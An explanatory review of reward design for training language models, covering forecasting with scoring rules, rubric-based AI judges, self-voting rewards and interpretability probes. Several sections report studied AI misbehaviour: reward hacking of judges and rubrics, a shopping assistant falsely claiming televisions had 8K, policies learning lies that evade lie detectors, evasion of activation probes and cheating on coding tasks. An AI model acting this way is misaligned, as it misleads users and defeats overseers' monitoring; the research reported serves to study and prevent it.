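Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The first 10,000 training questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and each included news headlines from before the forecast date. The researchers later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the model scored 0.215 before this training. Combining seven forecasts from the best trained model gave 0.190, better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's much larger o1.

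Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, so the market was still much more accurate than the model. But the model made a $52 profit in a simulation by betting one share on every question, compared with $39 for o1. A model can profit against a more accurate market if its forecasts use information that the price leaves out. However, simulated bets don't move prices, as real ones might.

The second study, *Future-as-Label*, used an automated process to write training questions from news articles, so it didn't need a market to supply them. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions, using the log score, and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, to 0.179. A model with seven times as many parameters scored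 0.211 without the training.

Calibration also improved. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 22 points to 10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped its Brier score and slightly worsened its calibration, so the training did more than smooth out random variation.

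In both studies, the researchers chose what the model would read. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained GLM-4.5-Air to look for evidence itself. The model could search a news archive, open articles and run calculations. It forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, and the archive showed only articles available by each date. The researchers could therefore use one outcome to score several forecasts, each based on different evidence.

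Training lowered the Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look worse than the earlier ones because many questions had several possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, giving a range of 0 to 2. Assigning equal probability to every answer would have scored 0.771. Polymarket's bettors still did better than the trained model, which on a typical question gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the market gave it.

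Better searching contributed only a small part of the gain. Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so it had mainly learned to turn evidence into better probabilities.

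Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and least with those made in the last three days.

### Choosing among proper scoring rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer, but they can still train different forecasters. The reason is in how quickly the average penalty grows as a forecast moves away from the true chance. For the rules here, it changes at the rate

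(p − q) × w(p)

where w(p) is a positive weight that depends on the rule. The rate is negative below q and positive above it, so honesty is best whatever the weights. The weights decide how strongly training corrects an error at each level of probability. The Brier score has a constant weight, while the log score has the weight 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is very large near 0% and 100%.

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five such rules by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each one, on the same 7,076 questions and with all other settings unchanged. Two of the rules, from the beta family, let the designer choose which probabilities get the most weight.

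| Training reward | Where the rule gives most weight | Brier score on 965 new questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Brier | Equal everywhere | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Log | Near 0% and 100% | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Spherical | Moderately toward 50% | 0.168 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | Low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | Near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

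About 28.5% of the events in the test happened. Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have scored 0.204, so the models' forecasts contained some information about individual events, but not much.

Beta(8,8) was clearly the worst for calibration. It barely rewards a policy for distinguishing 5% from 15%, which may matter here because most of the events were unlikely. The other four rules differed much less. The Brier-trained model was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, and a statistical analysis suggested that it drew the most useful information from the evidence. The log-trained model's forecasts had the least random variation. That would mainly help someone who acts on a single forecast, since averaging several forecasts removes much of the variation anyway.

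These differences need confirmation because the main comparison used one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall scores were unstable, but the contrast between more information and less noise remained. Answer length also varied widely, from about 360 tokens per answer with the spherical rule to 2,700 with Beta(8,8). The choice among sensible proper rules seems to matter less than whether the training algorithm preserves the rule's incentive.

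### How GRPO's division distorts the score

GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group instead of using it directly. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average doesn't change the average direction of training, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a scoring rule meant to reward honesty reward exaggeration instead.

For example (this one is not from the paper), suppose the true chance is 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 65% and 75%. Both are off by five points, so training should favor neither.

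| Advantage of the 75% forecast | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 75% forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses more, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. The division makes every win and loss the same size. The higher forecast wins more often, so training pushes the policy toward higher forecasts.

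Ye and colleagues give a general formula for large groups in which every forecast rests on the same evidence. Let q(k) be the true chance of outcome k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the group's scores if k happens. Training then pulls the forecast for k toward

target(k) = [q(k) / σ(k)] / sum over all outcomes j of [q(j) / σ(j)]

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This target equals the true chance only if all the standard deviations are equal.

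This example, which is also not in the paper, applies the formula to a yes-or-no question with a true chance of 70%. It assumes the policy is already doing well, so its forecasts cluster around 70% with a small standard deviation s.

1. If the event happens, the score is −(1 − p)². Near p = 0.7, it changes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times as fast as p, so σ(yes) is about 0.6s.
2. If the event doesn't happen, the score is −p². It changes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as fast as p, so σ(no) is about 1.4s.
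3. Dividing each chance by its standard deviation gives 0.7 / 0.6s = 1.167/s for yes and 0.3 / 1.4s = 0.214/s for no.
4. The target for yes is 1.167 / (1.167 + 0.214), or about 84.5%.

Training therefore pushes a policy with accurate forecasts of 70% toward 84.5%, and the target rises as the forecasts do. When forecasts are tightly clustered, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast, so once the forecasts reach 84.5%, the target is about 93%. If an event is more likely than not, this target is always above the current forecast, so training keeps pushing the forecasts toward certainty. When forecasts are widely scattered or there are more than two outcomes, the division can instead flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

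In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, ordinary GRPO produced the expected exaggeration. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and it gave a probability of exactly zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. But this model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for such text.

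Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division under two scoring rules. With Brier rewards, the final Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With log rewards, the Brier scores were 0.779 and 0.687. Unreadable answers caused some of the gap under Brier rewards, but the division also worsened scores on questions where both models gave valid forecasts. It made no significant difference to how often the model's top choice was correct, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

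### Leaked answers and wrong outcomes

A forecast is a fair test only if the model hasn't already been exposed to the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak: the material given to the model contains information from after the forecast date, or the model learned the outcome during its original training.

Either leak would reward the model for looking up or remembering the answer instead of weighing evidence. To keep the model from remembering answers, developers use events from after its training data ends. Ye's team was stricter and used only forecast dates after the model's public release. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that using only recent events leaves out most of history. A model trained only on questions from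 an economic boom, for example, might forecast badly in a recession. They suggest also using older events that models remember poorly, or invented events, but give no training results for these proposals.

A news search can leak an answer by returning an article with the wrong date, so for their 2025 test Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for articles that revealed too much and removed the affected questions. The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a researcher in June collects questions that are already settled, and one asks whether something will happen by December. It has probably happened, because a "no" normally can't be settled until December. The researchers therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, because on a second pass the model began to learn the outcomes themselves.

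The resolver's errors can also distort the reward, even though the policy can't influence them. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. If a resolver records the wrong outcome 5% of the time at random, the forecast that scores best on average for an event with a 70% chance is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. For a 99% event it is about 94%, so random errors make a policy too cautious, especially about near certainties.

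Systematic errors could do more harm than random ones. A resolver that relies on news reports might miss events that few journalists covered. The policy would then learn to predict whether an event will be reported rather than whether it will happen.

### Luck and delay

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, even when the outcome is recorded perfectly. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time, and in those cases a forecast of 50% scores better than the correct forecast of 70%. It therefore takes many events to show that forecasts are good, whereas a single check shows whether a calculator's answer to a sum is right.

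Lee and colleagues note that some kinds of event have few similar cases to average over. U.S. presidential elections, for example, happen once every four years, each in its own circumstances. For such events, they discuss training on the prediction market's price instead, since it already combines many people's judgments. For a single event, the price is usually closer to the true chance than the outcome recorded as 1 or 0. With enough similar events, the average outcome becomes more accurate than the price, because averaging removes luck but not a consistent error in the market.

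Suppose the true chance is 70% and the market price is always 10 percentage points too low. The market's squared error is 0.01. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so it becomes more accurate than the market after 21 events. Training only on prices would also make it hard for a policy to become more accurate than the market. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise by Danny Halawi and others, who accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

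Waiting for outcomes rules out most leaks but limits how much a model can practice. In FutureWorld's daily loop, the policy forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees. The system selects 500 questions a day, but over five days an average of 35.65% had no outcome available at the scheduled time. Some events had been postponed or canceled, and some sources were late. Han and colleagues discarded the questions without outcomes.

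That leaves about 320 questions a day, enough for ten training steps at the 32 questions per step that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. At this pace, its 10,400 steps would take almost three years. Discarding late results may also bias the training if, for instance, bad news tends to come out late. Questions that take months to settle don't fit into a daily loop.

Han and colleagues trained three small models in this way for eight days, and the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The models could search the web, including prediction markets, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look up the odds. That would make them less useful where no market exists, though the odds didn't leak the answer, since the outcome was still unknown.

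### When an answer can change the outcome

The argument for proper scoring rules depends on the assumption that the forecast doesn't influence the event. Ye's team states this assumption in its proofs, and training on past events guarantees that it holds. It also helps in practice, because one outcome is enough to score every forecast in a group, whether there are 4 or 16.

If a forecaster can influence the event, the Brier score also rewards making it more predictable, whether or not that is good for anyone. An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a 70% event, about 0.05 for a 95% event and zero for a certain one. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money, and the forecast would then earn an excellent score for predicting a failure it helped to cause. Xu and colleagues list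 this kind of feedback, between forecasts in use and the events they predict, among the problems for future research to solve.

Advice is harder to score because its purpose is to change what happens. If a model recommends one of three televisions and the customer buys it, nobody observes how satisfied the customer would have been with the other two. Scoring a group of 16 different recommendations would require 16 comparable customers, and their results would also depend on luck and on whether they followed the advice. Customers could rate the advice immediately to avoid the wait, but they would have to predict how well the purchase will turn out, and the model's words influence that prediction.

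### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator simulated consequences of an interaction before the evaluator rates the assistant. For example, a simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy, and a language model then predicts what the customer would discover after the purchase.

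In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said two of them did, while one trained on hindsight ratings said none did. The false answer can earn a good rating at the end of the conversation but not after the customer has seen the television.

The researchers measured satisfaction and true utility separately. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the utility is 0.8.

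During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, both rose. The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
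|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the consequences (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This supports OpenAI's decision after the GPT-4o episode to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

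The human study tested the finished assistants, but the training ratings came entirely from a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which also played the customer and worked out the consequences. These consequences were unusually easy to simulate because a product table listed whether each television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for the effects of career or medical advice over several years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

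They argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in a customer's expectations, because the simulator doesn't rely on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading it. But the assistant can still influence what the customer chooses. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, the assistant can earn a higher reward by recommending that brand.

Hindsight also depends on what the evaluator sees. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that an assistant had wrongly told them nothing was suitable. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the evaluator saw the full set of consequences, which could expose such mistakes, but in real life people rarely learn much about the options they turned down.

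### Laboratory measurements as rewards

A laboratory measurement is another outcome that persuasive writing can't change. For example, a model could propose a molecule and earn a reward based on how strongly the molecule binds to a target. Turtel's, Ye's, Han's and Liang's teams took the outcomes for their training runs from news, public data, prediction markets or simulations, not from laboratory measurements. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers applications in finance, weather, health, energy and operations. Lee and colleagues discuss AI scientists only as a possible future use of forecasting skills.

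Rewarding a model for its designs would raise the same difficulty as rewarding advice, because each proposal needs its own test. A group of 16 molecules would require 16 rounds of synthesis and measurement, and perhaps repeats to reduce measurement error. Having the model forecast the result of an experiment that a laboratory already plans to run would take less lab work, since one measurement could score all 16 forecasts. A reward model trained on past measurements would be faster still, but the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as it can in RLHF.

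## Rewards where no answer can be checked

Many requests have no answer key, and no later event will show whether a response was right. A patient may ask why a blood test came back low, or a research manager may ask which of two projects to fund. In 2025 and 2026, developers based rewards for such work on a judge model's rubric scores, agreement with the trained model's own most common answer, or readings of the trained model's internal state.

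### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Suppose a pregnant patient asks why her hemoglobin has fallen, and a judge model grades two answers against a short rubric. The rubric is invented for this example, but its criteria are like those in real medical rubrics.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that plasma increases more than red cells, which dilutes the blood | 5 | Met | Met |
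| Lists at least three symptoms of anemia | 3 | Not met (lists two) | Met |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 1 | Met | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statement | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A careless judge might wrongly credit the short answer with three symptoms and raise its reward to 1.0. A better judge would avoid that error. But suppose the long answer falsely warns that iron tablets are dangerous for every pregnant woman. Even if the judge catches this and marks the last criterion correctly, the long answer still wins. Only a better rubric would help, because this one gives nine times as much weight to coverage as to accuracy.

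In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models, which had no influence on training, marked the trained model's answers against the same rubrics. When the training judge credited a criterion it had not credited 25 steps earlier, the researchers counted that credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

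With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes, because in a separate test this judge agreed with human experts about as often as the panel members did.

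The weak judge would have looked much safer in a check before training. It agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, and only 10.3% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel refused. The share of wrong credits rose by about as much with larger policies of 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted statements that were merely on the right topic. The mix of errors hardly changed during training.

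The weak judge's reward kept rising, so it couldn't indicate when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the prompt contained only the question. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, it can't reveal a poor rubric, because it measures only progress toward that rubric.

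### A strong judge with a poor rubric

The researchers then had the panel compare the model's whole medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
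| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Over training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link to the rubrics is a correlation, since they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric.

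The size of the disagreement also depends on the judges' instructions. For the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors lower than a short, accurate one. No person compared the whole answers. In the same comparison on HealthBench's questions, the trained model scored only 0.24 points lower overall. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one still cut the drop in overall quality by more than half in both subjects.

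Some methods try to repair the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and fixes them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This could make it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a few easy criteria, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Giving the rubric's author a good reference answer also helps. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without one.

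### How far to trust an AI judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias includes preferences such as those for long answers, flattery, or assertions that the answer is correct. In this description, reward hacking is training that raises the bias instead of the true reward. Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges and report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

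Researchers can look for reward hacking by scoring the same answers with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps and checks whether the gap between the two scores grows. A judge that is consistently a little too generous shifts the gap by a constant amount, so only a change in the gap counts as evidence of hacking.

But the second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with judges that reason before answering learned to fool the stronger judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. In another study they cite, the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that a panel of all nine was worth only about two independent votes.

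A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might prefer the better of two essays because it is longer, and a policy trained with that judge may then learn to write long, bad essays. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a judge's reasons match those that people give. Judges with similar accuracy differed on this measure, and training judges only to give correct verdicts lowered their scores on it. Rewarding judges for good reasons as well as correct verdicts improved their accuracy on two benchmarks by an average of 5%, and policies trained with such a judge did 7% better at creative writing.

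Judgments about research are harder still, because even experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and keeping only strongly held judgments raised the researchers' estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

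The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

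Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on these pairs, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the differences between models may be luck, but no model scored well enough to suggest that it could supply a useful reward for research proposals. In the experiments with answer keys, judges that were right 81% of the time or less made policies worse. The labels are also opinions, so even a model that matched them perfectly would be predicting what researchers like, which may differ from what turns out to work.

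### The model's own majority as the answer key

The method in *TTRL* needs no judge because it rewards answers that match the model's most common one. This can work because a vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Among 64 samples, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. Training then rewards the same answers that an answer key would, and the model may go from 40% to nearly 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same process trains the model to stop giving the right answer.

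Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. Part of this gain may come from the model having memorized the problems, which may also explain part of its gains from random rewards.

At the start of that training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, a model might give 20 answers to one problem, of which three agree on a wrong number, one is right, and the other 16 are wrong in different ways. The wrong number wins the vote, so the rewards for those three answers and the right one are incorrect. But the other 16 correctly earn nothing, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

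This figure makes the reward look better than it is. Under GRPO, the three answers that share the wrong number each get an advantage of +2.38, and the rest, including the right one, get −0.42. Training therefore strongly reinforces the shared mistake, while the correct rewards only discourage answers that were already rare. Real gains have to come from problems where the vote is right. In one study in the survey, the vote was wrong on about 26% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in the 2024 AIME.

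The method has worked on small sets of problems. In one large comparison using training sets of ordinary size, every reward of this kind eventually failed, and even the most stable settings failed by about 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, also while the reward rose. Under voting, a policy can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

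Average accuracy can hide the early damage. Across three models in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved after training and only 0.7% went the other way, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. This can happen if the model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solved and stops solving those it got right only occasionally. Later training with a real answer key would need those occasional successes to reinforce.

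A little outside checking prevents much of this. JURY-RL translates the majority answer into a formal statement and requires a proof in Lean before using it as the answer key. If a problem has 16 sampled answers, the system checks only one. About one in six approved answers was wrong, yet policies trained with JURY-RL did as well as those trained on the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with JURY-RL and 35.56 with the true answers.

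Buying labels for some of the problems also works if the developer chooses the problems well. Labels for a targeted 20% of problems prevented collapse, but labels for a random 20% did not, probably because the label for a randomly chosen problem usually confirms an answer the vote already had right. On MATH-500, this would happen about three times in four.

Even a poor check can help if it doesn't decide the outcome alone. Liao's team used software tools to check answers, and only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in a vote among the model's answers beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that failed made results worse, presumably because many of them were correct. Methods that use no outside information have delayed collapse, but they can't correct a mistake that most of the model's answers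 share.

### Reading the model's internal state

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used their probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They applied a four-step method to Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters.

1. The model writes a long factual answer, and one probe locates the claims in it that could be true or false.
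2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
3. If it probably is, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but the reward training accounts for only part of this. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and 13 from fixing claims after the probe had flagged them. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 58% also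 depends on choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections each time.

Probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Rewards from the grader the probes learned from, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, would have cost an estimated $344,000. The probes were also better at picking the best of 256 corrections than Gemma was when it rated its own corrections from 1 to 10. The corrections the probes picked succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

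The monitoring caught only 56% of the false claims, and the system mishandled 42% of those. Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so a mistake the probes learned from Gemini could count as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the probes. The policy made as many factual claims as before (about 63 per answer), and the reward probes ranked corrections equally well on the original model's activations and on the trained model's. They attribute this to using a frozen copy of the original model, but say longer training might change the result.

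### Honesty or evasion

Even when the probe runs on a frozen model, the policy can find words that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, showed this with 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. In one pair, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

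Their lie detector was a simple probe on the original model's activations, trained on 5% of the examples. A lie earned 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if it was caught, while a truthful answer earned 1. These rewards imitate a rater who prefers the pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences generated from these values, then trained a policy with GRPO.

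If the detector catches a share d of lies at random, a lie earns 2 − 3d on average, so lying should earn more than telling the truth only when d is below a third. (This calculation is not in the paper.) In the experiment, policies became overwhelmingly deceptive even when the detector caught as many as 70% of the lies in the original data. They learned to write the kind of lies that the detector missed. After training, 93% of a policy's replies were deceptive when the detector caught 57% of the original lies, compared with 8% when it caught 95%.

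Two other choices affected the result:

- **The drift penalty.** With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought deception close to zero, and a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies. The penalty protected honesty here because the starting model was mostly honest.
- **The training method.** Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of compared replies, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. The policy never tries out replies of its own during this training, so it has little chance to discover which lies go unnoticed.

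Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. In their data, raising the detection rate from 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to about 1% of truthful replies. They tested only one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

When a probe reads the policy's own activations, the policy can also evade it by changing how it represents a lie or a harmful request. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the most direct form of training against a probe, which adjusts the model so that its activations move to the side the probe classifies as harmless, without turning the probe's output into a reward. With a frozen probe, the activations moved but the harmful behavior stayed. When the researchers kept updating the probe on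 the model's changing activations, harmful behavior fell and honesty improved, with little loss of general ability.

The new behavior was not always what a designer would want. The researchers had started with a version of Llama 3 modified to no longer refuse requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer was harmless, but the model had misread the request instead of declining it.

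The type of probe may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which policies learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that use attention to weigh different parts of the text. Prasad's team used attention probes, which may have helped prevent evasion. Internal readings have also reduced cheating on programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that one small model's cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% when they lowered the advantage of responses whose activations suggested a shortcut.

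Karnofsky suggested using such readings only for tests, because training on them could teach a model to disguise its internal state. The experiments with updated probes weaken this argument somewhat, because a probe newly fitted after the training could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model. But fitting a new probe takes examples correctly labeled as honest or dishonest, and Karnofsky was most worried about deception that people can't recognize. These small models also gave no sign of understanding that anyone was reading their activations.

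As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave propose training with one detector and keeping others aside to check whether the policy has adapted to the first. In their experiment, even the detector used in training remained partly useful. Many of the evasive policy's lies scored just under the alarm threshold but well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

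## Producing accurate rewards in quantity

In 2017, Christiano's team paid about $36 for 5,000 human comparisons, less than a cent each, because almost anyone could tell which of two short clips went better. Far fewer people can tell whether a legal argument is sound, and their time is expensive. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour in October for attorneys to train and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

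A human grader paid $400 an hour who spends ten minutes on each response costs about $67 per response. Grading the 5.3 million responses in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would cost about $355 million. Most graders presumably earn less, but even at $40 an hour the total would be about $35 million. Paying experts to build tasks with automatic graders is much cheaper, because those graders can then mark any number of attempts.

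### The price of a task

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI. They define a task as an instruction plus a grader. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. If a policy attempts a task 64 times, the usual price is $3 to $31 per graded attempt, and each reuse of the task lowers it.

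Many tasks also need an environment, such as a working imitation of a website where the policy can click and type. The research firm SemiAnalysis says these imitations cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack, though one copy can serve hundreds of tasks. Another complained that many copies on the market are too buggy to be useful.

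Total spending is harder to estimate. Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026, in Chinese) relays a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reports that Mercor, which hires experts on behalf of AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to those experts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. The figures for Mercor and the Chinese labs cover many kinds of training data and services, not only rewards.

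Computing costs more than any of this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers will soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because cheap tasks make poor use of expensive computing. Mechanize would profit from higher prices, but its reasoning holds if the estimate is roughly right, since a faulty $200 task would then waste about $2,400 of computing.

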